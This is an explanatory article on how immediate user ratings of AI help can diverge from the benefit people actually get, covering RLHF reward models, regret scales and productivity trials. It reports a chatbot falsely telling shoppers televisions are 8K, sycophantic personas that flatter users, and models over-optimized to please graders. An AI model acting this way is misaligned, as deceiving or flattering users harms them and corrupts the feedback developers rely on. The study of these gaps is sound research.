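# Measuring the gap between immediate user approval and realized benefit from AI assistance

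## Immediate approval, realized benefit and three kinds of gap

People usually judge an AI assistant's help before they know how it turned out. Developers use these judgments to compare models and train new ones. Researchers have begun to check the judgments against what happens to people afterwards.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution but cannot see the specifications of the three sets on sale. He asks the store's chatbot, which tells him that two of them are 8K, so he rates the conversation highly and buys one. The set that arrives is not 8K, and neither are the other two. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment built around shoppers in this position, in which a chatbot made this false claim about 8K.

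### Approval, with and without a forecast

The shopper's high rating is an example of immediate approval, a favourable judgment of an assistant's help that a user or evaluator makes before knowing its results. The simplest measure is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Rating scales can collect more detail. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) used a five-point scale for the AI-written overviews that accompany search results. A score of 4 or 5 opened a list of reasons for being satisfied, and anything lower opened a list of complaints. One user who had searched for a conference poster layout ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank.

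Developers also show people two answers and ask which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, and then reduced each response to A or B for training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

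Some approval involves no forecast. For example, a reader can tell immediately that a summary is too long. The shopper, however, is partly rating his own expectation of the television. His rating is foresight feedback, which depends on the rater's prediction of how the help will turn out. If the store had asked for his rating after he had plugged the set in, or after showing him a realistic simulation of doing so, it would have collected hindsight feedback.

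Liang and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. Let *s* stand for the facts (is this set 8K?) and *z* for the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. Let U(*s*, *z*) be the benefit he can expect if the facts are *s* and he acts on *z*. Then, slightly simplified:

- foresight value = the average of U(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from what the shopper now believes
- hindsight value = the average of U(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a source that the conversation could not influence

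Both lines include the shopper's state of mind, because it determines whether he buys the television or walks away. Only the first line also takes its facts from his state of mind. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by changing what he believes about the television, without any change to the television itself. The second line takes its facts from *s*, so changing his beliefs can't raise the value in this way, even if *s* comes from an imperfect simulation.

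The person who rates a response is often not the person who needed the help. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the data workers who rank model outputs and whose rankings become the "human preferences" used in training. These workers don't live with the results of the responses they rank. When a judgment depends on an outcome, they can only predict that outcome unless someone shows it to them.

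### Benefit as a comparison

Realized benefit is how much better off a person is with the help, by some stated measure, than they would have been without it or with other help. In the shopping experiment, the measure is a score of 0 for a shopper who buys nothing and −1 for one who buys a set without the required feature. A shopper who gets the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable set costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

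That score measures the shopper's outcome. The chatbot's benefit is the difference between that outcome and the one he would have had without it. If he would have guessed and bought the same wrong set, he scores −1 either way and the benefit is zero, however annoyed he is. If he would have left the store without buying anything, he would have scored 0, so the benefit is −1. We can't tell these cases apart by observing the unhappy buyer, because they differ only in what he would have done without the chatbot.

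Experimenters can't observe the same shopper both with and without the chatbot, so they randomly assign shoppers to groups that receive different help. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including how much they know about televisions, so any later difference between them comes from either the help or chance. The control group, used for comparison, gets either no help or another kind of help, and that choice changes what the trial measures.

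Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran two experiments that show both the use and the limits of the method. They created four personas from one language model by varying its instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy above agreement. Two others were sycophantic, meaning they tended to affirm the user's views whether or not those views deserved it. The baseline persona had no special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with a persona and rated it. In the other, 198 different people wrote two emails, received feedback from a persona and revised them.

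The emails improved by an average of 0.296 points on a 0–5 scale, as graded by another language model. That gain can't be credited to the AI, because no group revised its emails unaided and a second draft is often better than a first. Comparisons between the personas are more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

On satisfaction, the objective persona scored 0.641 points below the baseline on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.898 to −0.385. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval lies wholly below zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the lower ratings. For the quality of the final emails, the same comparison gave a difference of +0.027, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.179. Because this interval includes zero,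 Naveed and Fain detected no difference in quality. That doesn't show that there was none, but the interval does make a difference of half a point look implausible.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare results using the standardized effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around the mean. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot averaged 6.83 on a measure of willingness to recommend the service, against 4.73 in the control group. Dividing the difference of 2.10 by the standard deviation of about 2.4 gives roughly the 0.86 that the paper reports. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 80% of the chatbot group scored above the control group's average. Two weeks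 later *d* had shrunk to 0.32, which corresponds to about 63%.

Effects on approval and on benefit can both be reported as *d*, in standard deviations, but half a standard deviation of enthusiasm cannot be converted into standard deviations of exam marks. Subtracting one *d* from the other is therefore meaningless, though their signs can be compared.

### How a rating becomes a training target

Ratings do more harm when they shape the model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), than when developers only read them. Lambert describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model that has learned to continue text on examples until it answers questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them,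 and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual reward model assigns each answer a single number, *r*. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by a point, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to give high probabilities to the answers people chose, by minimizing the average of −log P over the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction.

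The reward model can score an unlimited number of answers that no person ever saw. It also gives similar scores to answers the raters could not tell apart. If a confident false claim about 8K pleased them as much as a true one, training does not favour the true one. Developers know that the score is a proxy for what they want, and they commonly subtract a penalty from it when the assistant drifts far from the model it started as. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the recorded preferences, but the target is still the same human judgments.

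User approval can affect a product through model selection as well as training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. An April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and the company also looked at such ratings when it tested candidate models with a small number of users before launch.

### Level, ranking and optimization

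An approval-benefit gap is any mismatch between the two quantities, and the phrase covers three situations that have different consequences.

In a **level gap**, a person's rating falls once they learn the outcome, as with the disappointed shopper. In the shopping experiment, one chatbot's mean rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after buyers learned what they had bought.

A **ranking gap** takes two assistants, X and Y. Write A for mean approval and B for mean benefit. There is a ranking gap when

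A(X) − A(Y) > 0 while B(X) − B(Y) < 0.

One kind of gap occurs when people like X better but do better with Y. Approval and benefit don't need a common scale for this comparison, because only the sign of each difference matters. To establish such a gap, a study has to show that both differences are real, ideally with one confidence interval entirely above zero and the other entirely below it.

By that standard, Naveed and Fain did not find a ranking gap. Their objective persona received lower approval, with no detectable difference in the quality of the emails. Under pressure, it kept to correct answers far better than the baseline, ending with 81.9% right on a set of factual questions against 59.6%. But those questions came from a benchmark, while the ratings came from people discussing topics such as the four-day workweek. Naveed and Fain note that they therefore cannot tell whether users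 would prefer the less accurate answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to showing a ranking gap. Participants randomly assigned a sycophantic assistant found it more understanding and helpful than others found a neutral one, and over three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. This is a ranking gap if their reported social satisfaction is accepted as the measure of benefit.

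In an **optimization gap**, approval and benefit rise together at first, then diverge as training continues. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which the true objective improves along with its proxy for a while, then gets worse as the proxy keeps rising. One could call this a ranking gap between an earlier and a later version of the same model, except that training on approval produced the later version, so the gap may not have existed when training began.

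Some invented numbers show how the three relate. Suppose three shopping assistants each serve a large random group, and another group shops without help.

| Assistant | Mean rating at once (1–5) | Mean rating after the outcome (1–5) | Mean benefit over no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.0 | 3.0 | +$10 |
| Birch | 4.6 | 3.6 | +$40 |
| Cedar | 4.8 | 2.5 | −$20 |

Alder and Birch both have a level gap of a full point, so a developer choosing between them on immediate ratings correctly picks Birch. Training can also be unaffected. If every answer's rating is one point too high, the differences between answers are still correct, and a Bradley-Terry reward model uses only those differences. But the inflation must be the same for every answer, and an equal average for two assistants does not guarantee that.

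Cedar breaks the pattern because its inflation is larger, at 2.3 points against Birch's 1.0. Birch leads by 1.1 points once people know the outcome, but Cedar's extra 1.3 points of inflation put it ahead by 0.2 on immediate ratings. This is a ranking gap, and the developer who trusts the immediate ratings ships an assistant that leaves customers worse off than having no assistant. A ranking gap can also exist without a level gap, since a pupil may keep liking a tutor that taught them little if nobody connects the tutor with the exam mark.

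When there is a level gap, the inflated rating misleads a shopper deciding whether to rely on a chatbot at all, or a store deciding whether to have one, because both need to know how good the help is in absolute terms. An even level gap does not, however, misdirect the choice between models or the training of one.

The same table can illustrate the optimization gap if its rows are read as three successive versions of a single assistant trained on immediate ratings. Approval rises from 4.0 to 4.6 to 4.8, while benefit rises from $10 to $40 and then falls to a loss of $20. A developer who compared ratings with benefit for the first two versions would have seen both rise, and would have had good reason to continue to the third.

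## Which outcomes count as realized benefit

Two assistants can swap places depending on which outcome researchers measure. Suppose X and Y both help people fill in tax forms. X saves each user 40 minutes, but in 5% of cases it makes a mistake that costs the user a £200 penalty. Y saves 25 minutes and causes the same penalty in 1% of cases. On time saved, X wins by 15 minutes. If researchers value an hour at £20 and subtract the average penalty, the order reverses:

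- X: (40/60 × £20) − (5% × £200) = £13.33 − £10.00 = £3.33
- Y: (25/60 × £20) − (1% × £200) = £8.33 − £2.00 = £6.33

This result depends on how much a user's time is worth. X saves 15 more minutes but leads to £8 more in penalties on average, so someone whose time is worth more than £32 an hour does better with X.

Users who rate the assistants on the day would probably prefer X, because they notice the time they saved and no penalty notice has arrived yet. Their ranking would differ from the ranking by realized benefit if benefit is measured in money, with time valued at £20 an hour, but would match it if benefit is measured in time.

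The outcomes that researchers use fall into four broad families: decision quality, task success, ability retained without help, and well-being or material cost.

### Decision quality

A typical decision study gives people questions with known answers and compares their choices with and without advice, usually within a single session. Researchers have often used easier measures. Many early studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) asked people which system they trusted. Others gave people a proxy task, such as predicting what the AI would decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these measures predict how well people decide.

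In one study, people saw 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It justified its answer either with photographs of similar meals or with a list of ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, and 62% preferred the version with similar meals. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and 63% of those who saw both versions preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who used the prediction task as a proxy for the real one would therefore have chosen the version that most people liked less when making the judgment themselves.

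The favourite, ingredient lists, was also less useful when the AI made a mistake. People then answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals. When the AI was right, they scored 81% with ingredient lists and 78% with similar meals, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the versions, so this falls short of a full ranking gap. If we take these figures at face value, ingredient lists lead to more correct answers when the AI errs less than about one time in six, so choosing between the versions on accuracy requires knowing how often the AI will be wrong.

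*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decision, but that doesn't show whether a person would have been right without the AI. So in 20 of the studies, people decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers could then count how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first rejected bad advice.

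The first answer roughly shows what each person would have done alone, though people can improve an answer on a second look even without advice. Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which measures to use. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise. Few of these participants faced the consequences of their decisions, so the studies provide little evidence about the later effects of bad ones.

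### Task success

Measures of task success include whether the code runs, how long the job took and what mark the essay received. Researchers usually collect them as soon as the person finishes. They work best when people agree on what a good result looks like. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), using the AI assistant Copilot raised quality scores on a planning task, but not on a poem or a written reflection. Copilot may help less with poems, but poems may also be hard to grade consistently, which could hide a real improvement.

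Measuring success at the end of the session also misses mistakes that surface later and effects on people who took no part in it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor is the user, but the notes also affect patients, their families and insurers. A study that measured only the doctor's time would count a quickly written note as a success even if it listed the wrong dose.

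### Ability retained without help

An assistant can raise someone's output while leaving them less able to do the work alone. Researchers test for this by taking the assistant away and measuring how well people perform, either immediately or after a delay. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Measuring output alone would have captured only the gains. Denton and colleagues add that people need this expertise to check what the AI produces, so losing it can eventually reduce assisted performance too.

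A test of unassisted ability can also exaggerate harm. Some skills are not worth keeping, and a person who will always have the tool may lose nothing that matters to them by forgetting how to work without it.

### Well-being and material cost

For help with a relationship or a career, the relevant outcome may come weeks or months later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose following up with users who agree to it, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale together with outcomes specific to the decision, such as progress towards a goal or reduced regret. Material costs, such as a penalty or a lost deposit, are easier to verify but narrow. A shopper who knowingly pays extra for a television he loves has lost money but doesn't consider himself worse off.

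Some measures fail to capture benefit even when taken over a long period. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms, first optimized for clicks, views and likes. Platforms later turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users stayed and kept engaging. People can keep using something that harms them, or stop using an assistant because it solved their problem.

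Long follow-ups also make causes harder to identify. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people already having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more often.

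Critics of long-term measurement add that follow-ups are noisy, easily biased and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree but reply that developers already optimize for engagement, which also has long-term effects on people's lives that no one audits. This is a good reason to collect follow-up data, but it doesn't show that the data are good enough to train on. The proposal is to use follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only after validation.

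### Tests of a good measure

A measure gives a credible estimate of benefit if it meets these conditions:

- It reflects what the user was trying to achieve.
- Researchers chose it before they saw the results.
- Whoever does the scoring does not know which assistant each person used.
- It covers costs that arrive late.
- It can detect an effect of a plausible size.
- Developers did not train the assistant on it.

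Even laboratory studies can leave the user's goal undefined. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. If participants don't know how heavily researchers will penalize each kind of mistake, they have to guess. A cautious person can then look biased only because they weighed the mistakes differently from the researchers.

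Choosing the measure in advance reduces the risk of chance findings. If two assistants are equally good and researchers compare them on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that they specify which changes they would regard as adverse, and why.

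*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, the trial of a career-coaching chatbot, meets some of these conditions but shows how hard it is to meet them all. The researchers registered goal progress as their main outcome before collecting data. When they later used a language model to grade how specific people's goals were, they gave it only the text of each goal, not whether the person had used the chatbot. The main outcome was not blinded in this way, because participants reported their own progress and knew what help they had received. Those who used the chatbot also felt more accountable for their goals, which may have made them work harder but may also have made them more reluctant to admit that they had done little.

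Delayed costs are often also rare, so they are easy to miss. If 5% of people who use tax assistant X incur a penalty, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a pilot study of 20 users will incur one, even if the researchers wait for every notice to arrive. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that rate and a 1% rate with another assistant, they would need roughly 280 users of each.

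The condition about training is the easiest to overlook, because a developer can violate it while every reported score improves. Suppose a company trains an email assistant on scores from a grading model, then reports that its emails score higher with the same model. The assistant may have learned to write emails that this model scores highly rather than more effective ones. Recipients' reply rates would be better evidence.

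### Hard cases

A sound decision can have an unlucky result. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast, only for the day to stay dry. They argue that researchers should compare a choice with the best one the person could have made with the information they had.

Their example of booking a flight shows how. A participant who books scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is delayed. One who doesn't book scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. With a probability *p* of delay, the expected scores are:

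- book: 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*
- don't book: −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* = −0.5 + 1.3*p*

The two expected scores are equal when *p* is about 36%. If the chance of delay is 20%, booking has an expected score of 0.20, compared with −0.24 for not booking. Booking is then the right decision, even though one in five people who book will score −1.

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know *p*. Sometimes they can measure a feature of the decision that usually goes with good results. In an investment exercise, *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) measured decision quality by changes in how widely people spread their money. It also asked people about their decisions before and after revealing how the portfolio had performed. Without such a measure, researchers can still use actual results if the groups are large enough for luck to even out. A single user's result is much weaker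 evidence, and an unlucky user may give a bad rating to good advice.

Testing what users learned can also mismeasure benefit when they wanted only an answer. A tourist who asks for a menu translation loses nothing if she can't translate the menu herself a week later, so a vocabulary test would measure a benefit she never sought. The same test is fair for a student who will soon take an exam in the language, even if she also asked only for the translation. Denton and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn about AI that bridges a skill gap "the user ultimately needs to close".

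An assistant can also change the user's goals. In the goal-setting trial, people rated the chatbot well above a written questionnaire on similar topics (*d* = 0.52), but two weeks later the two groups reported about the same progress (*d* = 0.08). But they were pursuing different kinds of goals. About 40% of the chatbot group's goals were unrelated to their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group. The chatbot group's goals were also much more specific, and it is harder to convince yourself you have made progress on a specific goal than on a vague one.

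The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have uncovered priorities that people found more meaningful, but progress scores could also rise if the chatbot talked people into easier goals. It would be better to ask everyone for their goals before the conversation, then measure progress on both the original goals and the new ones. If people dropped a goal, the researchers could ask them later whether they still agreed with that decision.

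The small difference in progress is also uncertain. The chatbot group scored 0.11 points higher than the questionnaire group on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.48. That interval includes 0.43, the chatbot's advantage over no support at all, so the trial can't rule out that its advantage over the questionnaire is just as large.

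A noisy questionnaire makes this problem worse. If only half of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences between them and the rest is noise, a true effect of *d* = 0.30 shrinks to 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21. An 80% chance of detecting it then requires about 350 people per group instead of about 175. Some questionnaires also miss effects because they measure the wrong outcome. One conversation about a deposit dispute with a landlord is unlikely to change anyone's general satisfaction with life, even if the advice was terrible. Asking whether the tenant got the deposit back would be more informative.

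### Who decides what counts as a benefit

All of this assumes that somebody has decided what the user is trying to achieve. The three main candidates are the goal the user stated, what the user would want after careful thought, and an expert's standard.

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. This answer succeeds if the user's stated goal is to feel better tonight. The user might reject it on reflection if it keeps them from facing the situation honestly for weeks. A therapist might judge it by whether it helped the user live with uncertainty.

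Researchers can record a user's stated goal beforehand, so they don't have to guess it. But people regularly ask for things they don't endorse, like the smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. Considered preferences avoid this problem but are harder to observe. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. This suggests that many people would, on reflection, choose accuracy over flattery, but we can't infer from a general survey answer what someone wants to hear about their own marriage. Asking people later is also problematic because the assistant may have influenced how they look back.

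Expert standards work well where there is a fact to get right, as with a tax form, but much less well for a choice between a better-paid job and more time with one's children. Denton and colleagues note that ideas of well-being vary between people and cultures, and that what benefits one person can harm others. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, by which values, and how the benefits and harms are distributed.

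Critics object that an assistant built to serve someone's long-term good is paternalistic, because it may lecture them or push them towards a life that its developers prefer. To address this, Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users of this mode could ask for a coach who challenges them or a "concierge" who simply does the job. The assistant would have to give reasons when it pushed back, and the user could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and say that someone should audit those too.

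This reply answers most of the worry about coercion, but not the question of who chooses the outcomes used to train the long-term mode. A user who switches it on may have little idea what those outcomes are. The same objection applies to current practice, because a developer who trains on immediate approval has also chosen a definition of what is good for people, namely whatever they like at the end of the conversation.

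The dispute matters less for measurement than for training. Training has to combine its aims into something that can be optimized, but a study can report several outcomes and let readers disagree about their importance. If one assistant does better on all of them, readers can rank it first without settling the dispute. If the outcomes conflict, as they do for the two tax assistants, users can weigh the minutes saved against the risk of a penalty themselves.

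## Later satisfaction, regret and self-estimated gains

Researchers can avoid choosing an outcome on a user's behalf by waiting, then asking the user whether the help was worth having. The user knows what they wanted and, by then, how things went. Researchers ask this in three main ways, and to answer each accurately, the user must have noticed different things.

Hindsight satisfaction is how pleased someone is once they have seen the result. A shopper who has bought a new television can report it accurately if he has noticed what the set does and how much that bothers him, even if he doesn't know what he would have bought in another store.

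*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions in cancer care, defines regret as distress or remorse that people feel when they realize or imagine that another choice would have left them better off. Regret also involves a sense of responsibility, which separates it from disappointment. A shopper whose new television breaks in its first week may be disappointed, but he regrets buying it only if he thinks he should have chosen differently. He can be wrong about that if he doesn't know how the other sets perform.

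A self-estimated gain is even harder to get right, because the person has to estimate the size of the difference ("AI saves me two hours a week"). That requires knowing how long the work took with AI and how long the same work would have taken without it. "The same work" is also ambiguous. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be right, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project. However, METR had designed two of the value questions to produce roughly matching answers, and the answers differed.

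### The Decision Regret Scale

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, introduced a short questionnaire to measure patients' regret about a decision, because they could not find a validated one. Patients think back to the decision and rate five statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers convert each answer to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 and average the five scores.

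| Statement | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 0 | 100 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 100 | 0 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 0 | 100 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 100 | 0 |
| The decision was wise | 0 | 100 |

Someone who gives the most favourable answer to two statements and the next most favourable answer to the other three has a score of (0 + 0 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 5 = 15. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a study of patients who had weight-loss surgery to qualify for a kidney transplant, classes scores up to 25 as mild regret and higher scores as moderate to strong regret.

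Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients who had faced different decisions. Patients answered its five items consistently (internal consistency of 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). Those with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflict over it (0.31 to 0.52). Regret was more weakly related to lower overall quality of life (−0.25 to −0.27). Squaring these last correlations shows that the two measures share only 6% or 7% of their variation. The scale is therefore a reasonable measure of how people feel about a decision, but a poor guide to how well they are doing.

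Later work supports the scale with some reservations. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, found an internal consistency of 0.74 among 704 patients, and a reliability of 0.71 when patients answered twice. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* reports that researchers have validated the scale only in patients, although some have adapted it for relatives. Anyone using it for decisions made with an AI assistant would have to validate it again and ask separately about the assistant. The scale's five statements concern only the decision, which a user may regret because they ignored the assistant's good advice.

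Low regret scores are common, which makes improvement hard to detect. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, 43% of patients scored zero and the mean was 11.7, so even an excellent adviser could not have lowered the average by much. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports a mean of 28.8 among 1,373 Canadians. The higher mean does not show that people with chronic pain get worse advice, because they were answering about their most difficult decision and some may have had no good option.

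Researchers can also look at what people do, such as returning a purchase or undoing a change that an assistant made. A return takes effort, so it is stronger evidence than an answer on a questionnaire. But the buyer has to notice the problem before the deadline and think it worth acting on. A buyer who would be $50 better off with a refund than with his television will still keep it if shipping costs $60. Other buyers return working televisions because they don't fit on the wall. A questionnaire can pick up regret too mild to act on, but neither method detects a mistake that nobody notices.

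### Experienced developers and their own stopwatch

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a direct test of self-estimated gains. In this METR trial, 16 developers each worked on a large public software project they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks they planned to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

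Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After many hours of experience, they estimated in a final survey that it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The data that contradicted the developers came from their own logs of how long they spent on each task. These logs were accurate. Where METR could check them against screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs showed 24%. The developers also knew which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they could not observe how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI. METR could estimate that because it had randomly assigned which tasks could use AI.

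After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they were getting something of value from it. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort. If ease counts as a benefit, continuing to use it was sensible, but their continued use doesn't make the estimate of time saved any more accurate.

The slowdown itself is out of date as a description of AI tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new ones, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes that the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most:

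- More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.
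- Those who ran AI agents in the background while doing other work found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR calls the results "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect has changed. Some of these problems were already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

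Other estimates from 2026 are much higher but do not come from randomized trials. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that they finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, which it treats as a soft upper limit on their real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

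Subtracting the 40 or so percentage points by which developers overestimated in 2025 is not a reliable way to correct such self-estimates, because nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment in the same people on the same measure. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. They know about the 2025 result and may have corrected for it or overcorrected.

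### Small tasks and the feeling of saving time

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people in the United States. They used tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, looking for a spelling mistake, summarizing a short article or writing a thank-you message. Each of the 12 kinds of task had an easy and a harder version.

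In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot. They rated their effort on a seven-point scale, and the researchers discarded wrong or careless answers.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
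| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but they expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easy versions people were 10 seconds slower with AI, partly because writing a prompt takes time. AI did reduce effort, though by less than people predicted.

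Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) again found that AI reduced effort without saving time overall in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a companion study of 1,237 people. They suggest that people may overestimate the time saved because the work feels easier. This might also explain the developers' estimates, although the developers gave mixed reports about effort.

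Most of these results concern forecasts, so they don't show what people believe after using AI. The third experiment comes closer to showing this. Some of its 592 participants first did two tasks with AI and others did two alone, then everyone chose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Working alone was in fact faster on easy tasks, so a little experience with AI had made their judgment slightly worse.

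Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured these choices within minutes, so the effect may fade. Crowd workers have little at stake, and AI may save real time on longer tasks. They also compared the averages of different, partly overlapping samples, so they can't say how badly any individual misjudged the savings.

### Do people judge better after the fact?

The argument that they do rests on four premises:

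1. The outcome has arrived and the person has seen it.
2. The person knows roughly what would have happened otherwise.
3. They can separate the effect of the help from luck.
4. They don't bend their answer to protect themselves.

Later ratings of an assistant are informed by the outcome, but they are not necessarily more accurate than immediate ones. In both cases, people don't know how the alternative would have turned out. Waiting also adds two sources of error, because people can then blame the adviser for bad luck and have more reason to defend a choice they have already made.

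Users remain unaware of an assistant's mistakes more often than it might seem, even long afterwards. Suppose a tax assistant overlooks a deduction worth £300. The user files the form, receives no penalty and is as pleased a year later as she was on the day. She has no regret because she never learns of the mistake, and asking her again in five years won't reveal it. An accountant who checked the form would find the missed deduction in minutes.

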